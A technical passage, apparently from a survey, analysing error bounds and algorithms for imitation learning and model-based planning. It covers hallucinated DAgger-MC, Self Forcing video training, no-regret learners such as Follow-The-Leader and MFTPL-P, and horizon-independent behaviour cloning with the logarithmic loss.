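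### The chain of bounds

With a deterministic environment and a blind rollout policy, error has a simpler form. Only one next state is possible for each state and action, so a model's error is the probability that it misses that state. The L1 distance is twice this probability. Theorem 8 then places a bound based on hallucinated error between the multi-step bound of Lemma 3 and the one-step bound of Lemma 2:

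ε_val ≤ multi-step bound ≤ 2M × Σ γ^t × (hallucinated error at step t) ≤ one-step bound, with the sum over t = 1, …, T − 1

The hallucinated bound is no larger than the one-step bound. When the model's state is still correct, the hallucinated error is just the one-step error. When the state is wrong, the error is at most 1, and the chance that the state is wrong at step t + 1 equals the hallucinated error at step t. The hallucinated sum is therefore at most the one-step sum plus γ times a hallucinated sum that is one step shorter. Repeating this argument until no steps are left gives the one-step bound.

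These are the bounds for three models with γ = 0.9, T = 15 and M = 1, the first two of them from the example in the previous section:

| Model | Multi-step | Hallucinated | One-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the first step, then returns to the right state | 1.8 | 1.8 | 13.9 |
| Wrong at the first step and never returns | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Right at the first step, then swaps the coin's two buttons | 0 | 12.1 | 67.3 |

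The first two models have the same one-step error, but only the one that recovers has a low hallucinated error. This explains why hallucinated training can help in Mini-Golf and Shooter. The third model is also useful, because a random rollout policy presses both buttons equally often, so swapping them doesn't change the values. But its hallucinated error is as high as possible from the second step on.

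Theorem 8 ranks bounds for a given model, but it doesn't prove that a model with lower hallucinated error plans better than one with higher error.

### Hallucinated DAgger-MC

Talvitie's algorithm for minimising this error, Hallucinated DAgger-MC, changes the training examples of DAgger-MC and uses a separate model for each step of a rollout. With T = 15, there are 14 models. Model 1 predicts the outcome of the first action from a real state, model 2 predicts the next outcome from model 1's sample, and so on. Each round works as follows:

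1. Choose a first state and action as in DAgger-MC, from a mixture of the current policy's runs and the exploration distribution ν.
2. From there, run the environment and the chain of models side by side, with the same random actions in both.
3. At each depth t, record the model's state, the action and the real next state, and add them to the dataset for depth t. (DAgger-MC would record the real state as the input.)
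4. After a batch of runs, update each model on its own dataset with a no-regret learner.
5. Plan with the new chain of models to get the next policy.

Let ε_model^t be the hindsight error at depth t, which is the lowest average probability of missing the real next state that any one model in the class achieves on the data for that depth. Let ε_regret^t be the learner's average regret there. If π̄ is the mixture of the learned policies and π is any other policy, Theorem 10 states that

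E[ V^π(s) − V^π̄(s) ] ≤ 8M/(1 − γ) × c(π) × Σ (ε_model^t + ε_regret^t) + ε_mc, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1

where s is a random start state, c(π) is the mismatch coefficient between π and ν, and ε_mc is the planner error, averaged over the rounds. The proof combines Lemma 1, which contributes the factor 4/(1 − γ), with the hallucinated bound, which contributes 2M. The step from the learner's average error to hindsight error plus regret is the same as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

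The guarantee is weak in numbers. Take γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, c = 2, T = 15 and a hindsight error of 0.01 at each depth. Once the regret has vanished, the model's share of the bound is

80 × 2 × 14 × 0.01 = 22.4

No policy's value can exceed 10, so a bound of 22.4 guarantees nothing, even though each model is right 99% of the time. With no planner error, the error at each depth has to fall below about 0.0045 before the bound excludes anything. The proof loosens the bound unnecessarily by dropping the factor γ^t from each depth. Restoring it lowers 22.4 to 11.1, which is still above 10.

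The assumptions are harder to satisfy in the game that motivated the algorithm. If a moving bullseye spends half its time in the middle of its target, any model that predicts from a single image will get the next image wrong at least a quarter of the time at depth 1. That depth alone adds at least 80 × 0.25 = 20 to the bound, even with c = 1. The experiments below succeed even though the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

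### Perfect models and best sets of models

If the model class contains a perfect model, the algorithm learns one at every depth in the limit. Model 1 trains only on real states, where the perfect model has no error, so a no-regret learner's average error goes to zero. Almost all of model 2's inputs are then real states too, so the perfect model's error on them also goes to zero. The same argument applies at each later depth.

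If the class contains no perfect model, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best set of models the class allows. The algorithm trains each model to minimise the error at its own depth, on the inputs the shallower models produce, and ignores how that model's errors affect the deeper models.

Suppose there are two candidates for model 1. Candidate A misses the real state 40% of the time and then produces a blank image, from which model 2 misses 90% of the time. Candidate B misses 45% of the time, but its misses only shift an object by one pixel, which model 2 can correct completely. If model 2 makes no errors on correct inputs, the total error over the two depths is 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 for A and 0.45 for B. The algorithm chooses A because A has the lower error at depth 1.

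The theorem's ε_model^t depends on the inputs that the learner's own models generated. A different model at depth 1 would have produced different data at depth 2, and regret doesn't account for this effect.

### The Shooter experiments

Talvitie compared the algorithms in Shooter over 50 trials, with both fixed and moving bullseyes. The model class contains a perfect model only when the bullseyes are fixed.

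| Algorithm | Fixed bullseyes | Moving bullseyes |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | poor | poor |
| DAgger-MC | good | fails |
| Hallucinated DAgger-MC | good, but below DAgger-MC | good |

DAgger's failure in both versions comes from the weak planner. With moving bullseyes, DAgger-MC failed whether it used a single model or one per depth, so the hallucinated version's success comes from its inputs rather than its separate models.

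With fixed bullseyes, hallucinated training was at a disadvantage because the deeper models still received noisy inputs. Those models should eventually become perfect, but that may take a very long time. Perfect models are rare in practice, so this loss matters less than the gain in the other version, but hallucinated training can still hurt performance when the model class is good enough.

The experiments also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. Early in training, deep rollouts produced nonsense, so Talvitie cut the training rollouts short, at depth 1 from round 10, depth 2 from round 20 and so on, which would reach the full 14 depths only in round 140. This doesn't affect the guarantee as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but the experiments measured results far from that limit.

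Using a separate model for each depth multiplies the number of models and splits the data among them, so Talvitie also tried one shared model with fixed bullseyes. It did well with short training rollouts, but its final performance got worse as the rollouts lengthened, even though the model class contained a perfect model.

The cause is a feedback loop. Suppose a rollout has lost all its targets by the fourth image, while the real game still has them. Training on this example then teaches the shared model to predict targets when its input has none. In the next round it may insert targets where they don't belong. This makes its training inputs worse, and it learns worse predictions from them. With a separate model for each depth, a model's parameters can't change its own training inputs.

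This collapse doesn't contradict the guarantee of Data as Demonstrator, which also uses a single model. A perfect model predicts every real state correctly, but given an image without targets, it need not predict that they will return. Its error on the hallucinated data can therefore be large, so ε_N can be large even when the class contains a perfect model. Talvitie observed that the earlier methods all limited the depth of their training rollouts, presumably to keep out the noisiest samples, but no theorem yet gives a principled way to choose that depth.

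### Rewards for impossible states

The discussion so far has assumed that the learner knows the reward function, but a reward function only has to be correct for states that can occur. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie asked what reward a planner should assign to a state that cannot occur.

In the version of Shooter used there, a hit produces an explosion whose shape shows whether the agent has earned 10 or 20. A model that predicts each pixel from a 7 × 5 window can't always detect the bullet under a target, so it sometimes draws the explosion wrongly. A reward function that recognizes only correct explosions then gives nothing for the simulated hit. If the real shot hit a bullseye, it would be better to give 20 for the malformed image, but nobody could write that rule in advance because it depends on the particular model's errors.

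The solution is to train the reward function on hallucinated states too. The environment and the model again run side by side with the same actions, and the learner fits a reward function R̂ that predicts the *real* reward from the *model's* state. Theorem 5 of the 2018 paper bounds the value error by the hallucinated reward error alone:

ε_val ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) × (average difference between the real reward at step t and R̂'s prediction from the model's state), summed over t = 1, …, T

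This bound contains no term for the error of the dynamics model. A model can get every state wrong without loosening the bound if the rewards along its rollouts are right. Talvitie also proved that the bound is never looser than the sum of the reward error on real states and the hallucinated error of the dynamics.

The new version of Hallucinated DAgger-MC has a matching guarantee, in which the factor 4/(1 − γ) × c(π) multiplies the reward function's hindsight error and regret. In the previous numerical example, an average reward error of 0.01 at each of the 15 steps gives a bound of 6.4, plus the planner error. The 6.4 is below the maximum of 10 but still far from tight. The main benefit is that the guarantee can now hold without an accurate dynamics model. It still assumes determinism and a blind rollout policy. With a random reward, such as a coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails,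 even a perfect model would have a reward error of one half.

Talvitie tested three versions of Shooter, again with 50 trials each:

- With a perfect dynamics model available, Hallucinated DAgger-MC did slightly worse than DAgger-MC when both used the true reward function. Learning the reward on hallucinated states closed the gap.
- With moving bullseyes, the learned reward functions did better than the true one, and hallucinated reward training did best. It even lifted DAgger-MC above random play.
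- With the 7 × 5 window, Hallucinated DAgger-MC failed with the true reward function and did poorly with one learned from real states. With hallucinated reward training, it did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

The 7 × 5 result is the most informative because it shows that stable rollouts aren't enough if the reward function can't assign accurate rewards to them. All three tests used a single dynamics model trained on only the first one or two steps of each rollout, so the theorem doesn't cover them either.

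The guarantee again does not ensure the best combination of dynamics and reward models. The algorithm trains the dynamics model first and then fits the reward model to it, but a less accurate dynamics model might have made the rewards easier to predict. Talvitie suggests training the two together, as the Predictron and the Value Prediction Network (both 2017) arguably do by adapting the dynamics solely to predict rewards. This is difficult because rewards are often sparse, whereas every state provides a detailed label for training.

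### Comparing whole distributions

The coin problem arises from pairing one generated run with one recorded run. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains video generators without such pairs. These models produce a video a few frames at a time, each conditioned on the frames before it, so errors accumulate as they do in a rollout. Earlier methods gave the model real previous frames during training, sometimes with added noise. In Self Forcing, the model generates an entire video from its own frames during training, and the loss compares the distribution of generated videos with that of real ones.

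This loss avoids the coin problem in principle. A perfect model would generate a heads video half the time and a tails video the other half. This matches the real coin's distribution, so the loss is zero, and the environment doesn't have to be deterministic.

For planning, such a loss would connect to Lemma 3, which doesn't assume determinism either. If the L1 distance between the real and predicted distributions of whole rollouts is δ, the distance at any single step is at most δ, and for γ = 0.9, T = 15 and M = 1 the value error is at most 7.9δ. But the distributions would have to match for each starting state and first action, because a model that matches only the overall mixture could assign outcomes to the wrong actions. Estimating a distribution for each state and action would also take many real outcomes from similar situations, whereas hallucinated replay needs only one. Huang and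 colleagues condition on text prompts, don't study planning and prove no such bound.

Their experiments do show that the inputs matter. These are scores on VBench, an automatic test of video quality, for models trained with the same distribution-matching loss:

| Previous frames during training | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real, with added noise | 82.76 | 80.56 |
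| The model's own | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The frames here are compressed, and each covers several frames of the final video. When models generated one frame at a time, which gives errors more chances to accumulate, only the model trained on its own frames kept its score. Quality still declined in videos much longer than those in training. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colour shifts and blurring can persist even without a mismatch between training and use, so training a model on its own frames doesn't remove every source of error.

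The distribution-level loss in the main version of Self Forcing compares the model with a large pretrained video generator instead of real videos, so a perfect model would incur a loss wherever the generator is wrong. This version also minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, which penalises a model heavily for generating things that never happen but only mildly for leaving out things that do. If a model of a fair coin always generates heads, its reverse KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, while its usual KL divergence is infinite. A perfect model still has the lowest loss if the generator is accurate, but training with a limited model class may choose a model that ignores some outcomes, which would mislead a planner. *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that such losses can suppress diversity.

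### Keeping the pairs consistent

Many video methods still pair generated inputs with recorded targets. *RynnUnify* (2026) replaces past clips with generated ones and keeps the real continuation as the target, which is effectively hallucinated replay. *Frechet Forcing* (2026) identifies a problem with this approach. When the whole history is generated, its last frame no longer fits the first frame of the recorded continuation, and the model learns to redraw the scene abruptly. *Frechet Forcing* therefore generates most of the history but keeps its final part real. This restores continuity, but the model then trains on a history it will never have in use.

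In 2014, Talvitie had already suggested a more general approach for random environments, which was to make the generated sample match the recorded outcome, perhaps by rejecting samples that don't. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) do something close to this in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*. According to *The Past Frames the Future* (2026), a survey, their method partly covers real frames with noise and lets the model reconstruct them. With moderate noise, a recorded coin showing heads should still show heads after reconstruction, though with the model's typical flaws. The survey adds that histories built from real frames only approximate those the model meets in use. More noise would make the errors more realistic, but would also make the coin more likely to change sides.

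Po and colleagues avoid the conflict by playing the model's own videos backwards. A generated video starts from a real frame and gradually deteriorates, so the reversed video starts with flawed frames and ends with the real one. Because the flawed frames were generated from the real frame that serves as their target, the pair always belongs to the same outcome. They add these reversed videos to the training data over several rounds, as DAgger does, but without an expert. The method assumes that a reversed video is still plausible once the text prompt mentions the reversal. This assumption is much stronger for a planner, whose model must predict the effects of actions in the real direction of time. For example, a ball that rolls into a pit doesn't roll out when the agent repeats its actions in reverse.

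## What must the learning algorithm be able to do?

The guarantees for DAgger, AggreVaTe and the model-learning algorithms all assume a no-regret learner. Ross and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that this assumption is stronger than those of earlier reductions, since forward training and SEARN need only a method that classifies well. Whether a learner has no regret depends on the loss and the policy class, and retraining on all the data, as DAgger does, doesn't always give a no-regret learner.

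### Why retraining on all the data can work

Retraining on all the data is Follow-The-Leader, which in each round uses the policy with the lowest total loss so far. To bound its regret, imagine a second learner that is always one retraining ahead, so that in round n it already uses the policy the real learner will adopt in round n + 1. This imaginary learner never has positive regret, because its choice in every round already takes that round's loss into account. The real learner's total regret is therefore at most the sum, over all rounds, of

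ℓ_n(π_n) − ℓ_n(π_{n+1})

This is how much one retraining improves the loss on the newest data. If retraining barely changes the policy, the regret is small.

Strong convexity keeps these changes small. Suppose each loss curves upwards at least as fast as the parabola (α/2)x², and its slope is never steeper than G. After n rounds the total loss has a curvature of at least nα, so the newest loss can move the lowest point by at most G/(nα). That changes the newest loss by at most G²/(nα). The sum of 1/n over N rounds is at most ln N + 1, so the average regret is of order log N / N. Cheng and Boots give the constant:

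average regret ≤ (G²/2α) × (ln N + 1)/N

The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) introduces its subject with a simple example. In each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, then sees the true number and incurs the squared difference as its loss. Follow-The-Leader guesses the average of the numbers so far, and the nth number can move that average by at most 1/n. Here G = 2 and α = 2, so the average regret is at most 0.20 after 20 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

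The kart is a harder case because its steering rule has 1,425 weights, and the roughly 1,000 pictures from a first lap can't determine them all. The squared error is therefore flat in more than 400 directions. Ross and colleagues added a small penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty supplies all the curvature in the flat directions, so α is 0.001 and the constant G²/(2α) is 500G². After 20 rounds the bound on the average regret is about 100G², which guarantees nothing unless the loss barely changes with the weights.

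### When the leader keeps changing

Without curvature, a small change in the totals can send the leader from one end of the class to the other. Suppose that the class contains two policies, A and B, and that the learner starts with A:

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Totals before the round (A, B) | Learner's choice | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0 | B | 1 |
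| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5, 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5, 2 | A | 1 |

If the losses keep alternating, the learner has a loss of 1 in every round, while A and B each average about 0.5. The learner's average regret therefore stays near 0.5 however long it trains.

Letting the learner choose a weighted average of A and B doesn't help, because the loss is then linear in the weight and always has a minimum at one end. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that Follow-The-Leader's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when losses are linear, although a suitably rounded set of choices can restore the logarithmic rate.

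Other algorithms avoid the problem by changing their choice more gradually, but they usually learn more slowly. Ross and Bagnell give 1/√N as the general rate at which average regret shrinks over N rounds, and 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, as the ideal rate. For a lap of T = 1,000 decisions, reducing average regret to 1/T takes about a million rounds at the general rate and about 10,000 for Follow-The-Leader with a strongly convex loss, ignoring constants.

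### What strong convexity leaves out

Cheng and Boots show that AggreVaTe's loss is strongly convex if the action is a weighted sum of features, the cost of each decision is strongly convex in the action, and either the expert's future cost is the same in every state, or time is continuous and the action enters the dynamics linearly. DAgger with a squared loss and a linear policy meets these conditions because its cost measures disagreement with the expert, so the expert's own future cost is zero in every state.

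Button presses don't fit this description. A linear rule presses a button when its weighted sum is positive, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the decision unchanged and occasionally flips it. The 0–1 loss is therefore flat except where it jumps, with no slope to follow and no curvature. For rules such as decision trees, it is hard even to define convexity.

Neural networks also fail because their loss is generally not convex in the weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct output equals the input. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), always outputs zero. A convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

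Ross and colleagues dealt with button presses by minimising a convex loss that is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, such as the hinge loss. But a class can contain a policy with a low 0–1 loss and none with a low hinge loss. Suppose an expert always presses a button, and the learner presses it when w·x is positive, where x is 1 in 90% of states and −20 in the rest. Any positive w gives the right answer in 90% of states, but its mistakes in the others are very confident and add heavily to the hinge loss. The hinge loss is lowest, at 0.945, when w = −0.05, and that policy is wrong in 90% of states.

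In this example, DAgger's guarantee would use an ε_N of 0.945, although the class contains a policy with an error of 0.1. The learner would have no regret on the hinge loss even though it chose the worse policy.

### Why one policy per round isn't enough

In 2022, Li and Zhang proved that no algorithm can, in general, keep its regret low on the 0–1 loss itself, rather than on a substitute loss, if it has to use a single policy from the class in each round. This holds even if the algorithm picks the policy at random.

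Their proof uses a task with a start state and two rooms. Pressing left at the start leads to the left room, and pressing right leads to the right room, where the learner stays until the end. In the left room, pressing left costs 1 at every decision, and in the right room pressing right does. The expert goes left and then always presses right, at no cost. If it found itself in the right room, it would press left. The class contains two policies, one that always presses left and one that always presses right. With T = 100, these are their rates of disagreement with the expert:

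| States visited by | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 |

Each policy does badly in the states it reaches and well in the states the other reaches, so the learner loses at least 0.99 in every round, whichever policy it uses. The losses in each row add up to 1, so over any sequence of rounds one of the two fixed policies has an average loss of at most 0.5. The learner's average regret therefore never falls below 0.49.

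A learner facing an ordinary opponent could protect itself by choosing between the policies at random, because the opponent would have to fix the losses before seeing the choice. But in imitation learning, the chosen policy determines the states, and so the losses.

Li and Zhang's remedy is to toss the coin at every decision instead of once per round. If the learner presses left with probability 50.5% each time, it disagrees with the expert half the time. Either fixed policy would disagree equally often in the states this mixture visits, so the learner's regret is zero. Its total cost is 49.5, compared with 99 for each policy alone, so the mixture is better than any policy in the original class.

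This makes low regret possible because each round's states are fixed once the round ends, so the mixture's loss on them is the weighted average of its members' losses. Learning the weights is therefore an online problem with linear losses. Follow-The-Leader can fail on such problems, but algorithms such as Hedge, which lowers a policy's weight exponentially as its losses add up, achieve average regret of order √(ln B / N) for a class of B policies. The final guarantee is still an average over rounds, so after training the learner picks one round at random and uses that round's mixture for the whole run.

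Tossing the coin once per run doesn't work. Li and Zhang found this error in a theorem in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017). In the two-room task, a learner that picks left or right for the whole run has a cost of 99, but the loss that the theorem minimises gives an extra cost of 49.5. The loss pools the states of both runs as if the choice of policy were independent of the room, but the policy that always presses left is always in the left room.

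A practical drawback of Hedge is that it stores a separate weight for every policy in the class. Li and Zhang therefore built algorithms that only need an *oracle*, a procedure that finds the policy in the class with the lowest cost on a given dataset. The simpler one, LOGGER-M, adds examples with random costs to the data, calls the oracle, repeats this many times and mixes the resulting policies. It works for classes with a *small separator set*, a small set of states such that any two policies in the class disagree on at least one of them. Only a few classes, such as simple logical rules, are known to have one.

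A stricter goal is low *dynamic* regret, which compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states. This would remove a weakness of ε_N, which requires one policy to do well on all the states that earlier, worse policies visited. But Li and Zhang proved that an efficient algorithm can achieve low dynamic regret in general only if efficient algorithms also exist for a class of problems believed to be hard, such as finding an equilibrium in a two-player game. The mixture of 50.5% and 49.5% is a small example of such an equilibrium, since neither policy does better than the other in the states that the mixture visits.

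### A guarantee for any policy class

Their 2023 paper replaces the separator set with an assumption about states. Li and Zhang assume that the learner can draw states from a *covering distribution* d₀, under which no state is much rarer than it is under any policy the learner might use. For every mixture π of policies in the class and every state s,

d_π(s) ≤ d₀(s)/σ

where σ is between 0 and 1, and larger is better. Their algorithm, MFTPL-P (Mixed Follow the Perturbed Leader with Poisson perturbations), repeats these steps:

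1. Run the current policy, sample K of the states it visits, ask the expert for the right actions and add them to the data.
2. Draw a random number of states from d₀ and give each one a random action as its label.
3. Call the oracle on the real data together with these fake examples, to get one policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new fake examples until there are E policies.
5. In the next round, pick one of the E policies at random at every decision.

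After the last round, the algorithm returns the mixture from a round chosen at random.

The fake examples shift each policy's total loss by a random amount, so a tiny difference in loss no longer decides which policy leads. In the alternating example, a large enough shift makes A and B almost equally likely to lead, and the learner then loses about 0.5 per round, the same as the best fixed policy. The mixture in step 5 handles the problem of the two rooms.

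The guarantee holds for any finite class of policies with a finite set of actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret adds at most ε to the total cost after

u²T² × √(|A| ln B) / (ε²√σ)

expert labels, where |A| is the number of actions. With u = 2, T = 100, four actions, ln B = 100 (about 10⁴³ policies), σ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 8 million labels. The number of oracle calls grows much faster, with the fourth power of uT/ε, and comes to about 26 quadrillion. The algorithm is efficient in the theorist's sense that the numbers grow polynomially, but nobody could run it at this size.

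The requirement on the covering distribution is also strong. For system identification, ν only had to cover the states of a good comparison policy, but d₀ has to cover the states of every policy in the class, including the bad ones. If a thousand policies lead to a thousand separate regions, σ is at most 0.001. The number of labels needed grows only with 1/√σ, though, so covering a thousand regions takes about 32 times as many labels as when σ is 1, and the fake examples need no expert.

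MFTPL-P reduces the regret but does not change ε_N, and with some classes a low regret is harmful, as in the example of the two roads. For a similar task, Li and Zhang prove that any no-regret learner must use the worse policy almost all the time. Their result holds for the 0–1 loss and for cost-to-go, and it still holds when the learner may mix policies.

### Bootstrap-DAgger

Because d₀ is seldom available, Li and Zhang also propose Bootstrap-DAgger, which needs no extra states. It trains each of the E policies on a random resample of the real data, drawn with replacement, instead of adding fake examples. Each policy trains on about 63% of the distinct examples, and the policies differ because their resamples do.

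Li and Zhang tested both algorithms on the simulated robots Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. Each expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and its actions included random noise. All methods received 50 new labels per round. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested each trained policy with 25 runs. MFTPL-P used 25 policies and 15 fake examples for each. Its d₀ consisted of states from ten earlier runs of DAgger. Li and Zhang admit that this gave MFTPL-P an unfair advantage.

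Adding fake examples improved on DAgger in most of the Ant and Hopper tests with linear policies, which can't match these experts. Performance rose and then fell as the number of fake examples grew. Fake examples drawn from DAgger's states worked better than ones spread evenly over the state space.

With neural networks, MFTPL-P did best in most tests, and Bootstrap-DAgger with 25 policies was about as good. With five policies, Bootstrap-DAgger beat DAgger and cloning in every test except one on Hopper, where the class contained the expert's average behaviour and it tied with DAgger. Its lead was largest when the networks were too small to match the expert. With a single policy it did worse than DAgger, which is unsurprising because more than a third of the data is left out of that policy's training. Training five policies took about twice as long as DAgger.

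Li and Zhang then checked where the gain came from. On Ant and Hopper, a single network trained on data collected by five policies did about as well as Bootstrap-DAgger. Five networks trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. So the improvement came from collecting more useful states, and averaging several networks at test time contributed little.

These results support using several policies to collect data, but they don't test the theorem. The theorem concerns discrete actions, the 0–1 loss, a perfect oracle and a mixture from a randomly chosen round. The experiments used continuous actions, squared error and 2,000 steps of gradient descent, and averaged the outputs of the last round's networks.

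### Best, mixture or last

The theorems give guarantees for the best policy in the sequence and for the mixture policy, but the experiments above evaluated the last policy, as practitioners usually do. The last policy is safe only if training also settles down. In the two-room task, DAgger with the 0–1 loss never settles, because it alternates between two policies, each of which looks better in the states the other has just visited.

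Ross and Bagnell give one sufficient condition in Lemma 4.2 of their 2012 paper. Suppose that the state-action distributions of the learned policies end up within an L1 distance ε* of some fixed distribution. In the limit, the last policy's total cost is then at most

C_rng/(1 − γ) × ε*

above that of the mixture, where C_rng is the range of the costs. The reason is that a policy's total cost is 1/(1 − γ) times its average cost under its own distribution, so policies with similar distributions have similar costs. With γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 and ε* = 0.05, the last policy is at most 0.5 worse, out of a possible 10. Ross and Bagnell don't guarantee that the distributions converge, however.

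Convergence does follow if the ratio θ from the section on DAgger (the loss's sensitivity to the data-gathering policy, divided by its curvature) is below 1. Cheng and Boots show that each retraining then moves the policy by less than its average distance from its predecessors, so the sequence contracts. Their theorem assumes less about the policy class than DAgger's guarantee does. For each policy, the class must contain one that does well on the states that policy visits, but no single policy has to do well on the states visited by every policy.

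When each round collects only a few runs, the last policy has an error of order 1/m, where m is the number of samples per round. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this error, but collecting more data in each successive round does. The usual method of testing every policy and keeping the best has an error of the same order, so using the last policy instead is only slightly worse if θ is below 1.

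If θ is above 1, the learner has to change the problem. One option is to let the expert make some of the decisions. For θ = 2 and T = 100, Cheng and Boots's condition requires the expert to make more than 99.3% of them, and the bound then includes the largest possible penalty for mixing.

A better option is to add the loss on the expert's own states to every round, with a weight λ greater than θ − 1. In the two-decision problem where AggreVaTe diverged, θ is 10, and the learner's number x went from 1 to 10, 55 and 220. With λ = 19, the same start gives 1, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and x keeps shrinking towards the correct value of 0. DAgger's usual first round of demonstrations doesn't have this effect, because its share of the data falls with each round. The drawback of the added loss is that the error of the best policy in the class is multiplied by up to 1 + λ, so with λ = 19 the method is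 only attractive if that error is very small.

### Neural networks and labels on demand

None of these results gives a useful advance guarantee for a deep network. The logarithmic rate needs a strongly convex loss, and a deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Li and Zhang's theorem covers networks in principle, because a network stored in a computer has finitely many possible settings. But 5,000 weights of 32 bits each give ln B ≈ 110,000, which raises the number of labels needed in the earlier example from 8 million to about 270 million. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network in the class, while gradient descent may find only a fairly good one.

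Cheng and Boots observe that AggreVaTe has worked well with neural networks even where nobody could verify its assumptions. They suggest that their analysis may explain this because it is based on how much the loss's gradient changes from round to round. They offer no proof for losses that aren't convex.

The after-the-fact bound from the section on DAgger still holds for any training method, even for a network whose regret is unknown. It uses the average loss of the new policies on their own fresh runs. If that average is high, though, it doesn't show whether the class is too small, the optimiser got stuck or the policies keep changing.

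All these methods also need an expert throughout training. Li and Zhang count labels and rounds separately, because an expert can label a large batch at once, or share it with others, but each round has to wait for the previous one. A variant of their 2022 algorithm, LOGGER-ME, uses an extra set of runs in each round to predict the next loss. With u = 10, T = 100 and a target of ε = 1, it needs on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for LOGGER-M. Both need about a million labels, again ignoring constants. At one label per second, one person would take about 35 eight-hour days to supply them.

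## When is asking the expert better than copying demonstrations?

DAgger and similar algorithms need an expert who is available throughout training, while behaviour cloning needs only recorded runs. The T²ε bound on cloning was the main reason to accept that requirement. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this reason is much weaker than it looks if the policy class contains the expert.

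### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

Their learner minimises the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a run is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so the learner picks the policy that makes the recorded runs most likely.

Let n be the number of recorded runs, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and R the most that one run can cost in total. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ

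J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon T doesn't appear in the bound. A short argument shows why when every policy in the class Π is deterministic. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at some point in a fraction p of the expert's runs. The chance that n recorded runs include none of these is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). By a union bound over Π, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the recordings has a p of at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

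As in the proof of the T²ε bound, the learner and the expert stay in the same states until the first departure, so p is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A run with a departure adds at most R to the cost, so the total extra cost is at most R × ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The learner has more chances to go wrong in a longer run, but there are also more chances to detect a bad policy from each recording. Using the logarithmic loss extends this reasoning to classes that contain random policies, such as neural networks that output probabilities.

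With ln|Π| = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded runs, the extra cost is at most 0.083R. If the only cost is 1 for failing the task, R is 1 and the learner fails at most 8.3 percentage points more often than the expert, however long the task is. If every decision can cost 1, R equals T, and for T = 100 the extra cost is at most 8.3.

The result also depends on using one policy for all decisions. With a separate policy for each decision, as in forward training, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T. In the example it rises from 100 to 10,000, which makes the bound useless. When every decision can cost 1, the number of runs needed is again quadratic in T.

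An expert that randomizes its actions is harder to copy. The extra cost is of order √(σ² ln|Π| / n), plus a smaller term, where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected cost. Halving the extra cost takes four times as many runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. Since σ² is at most R², the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon if R is fixed. If R equals T, the number of runs needed can grow with T². It grows more slowly if no single action changes the expert's cost-to-go by much in either direction.

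Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d and from 50 to 300 on Beamrider, scaling the rewards to keep the expert's total constant. The cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with the horizon, and on Beamrider it shrank slightly. The shortfall did grow with the horizon when a small language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complex with length, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity supports that explanation.

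In all these tests the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so its policy class contained the expert. The theorem still doesn't cover Walker2d, because its actions are continuous and the learner never matches the expert's exactly.

### How this fits with the quadratic bound

The T²ε bound still holds, and some problems reach it. But ε is an error rate, and the older analysis needed a separate bound on how small ε would be after training on n recorded runs. That bound is usually of order ln|Π|/n, which makes the combined bound of order T² ln|Π|/n. Each of the two bounds is tight, but on different problems, so the combined bound need not be tight.

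An error rate of 1/n can occur when errors are clumped, for example when one run in n is of a rare type in which the learner is wrong at every decision. Each such run adds a cost of at most T, so the average extra cost is at most T/n. The factor T² arises in the opposite case, when the learner makes a single fatal error at the start of a fraction εT of the runs. But such errors would show up in n recordings unless εT were about 1/n or less, and then T²ε is again about T/n or less. With T = 100 and n = 1,000, the older analysis allows an extra cost of 10, but the true figure is about 0.1 in both cases.

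### What interaction can still add

Foster and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better in general, even if it can ask the expert for labels in every state it visits. For any n and T, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate experts in which every learner's extra cost after n runs is at least a constant times T/n. The expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 1, so DAgger should do well on this kind of problem.

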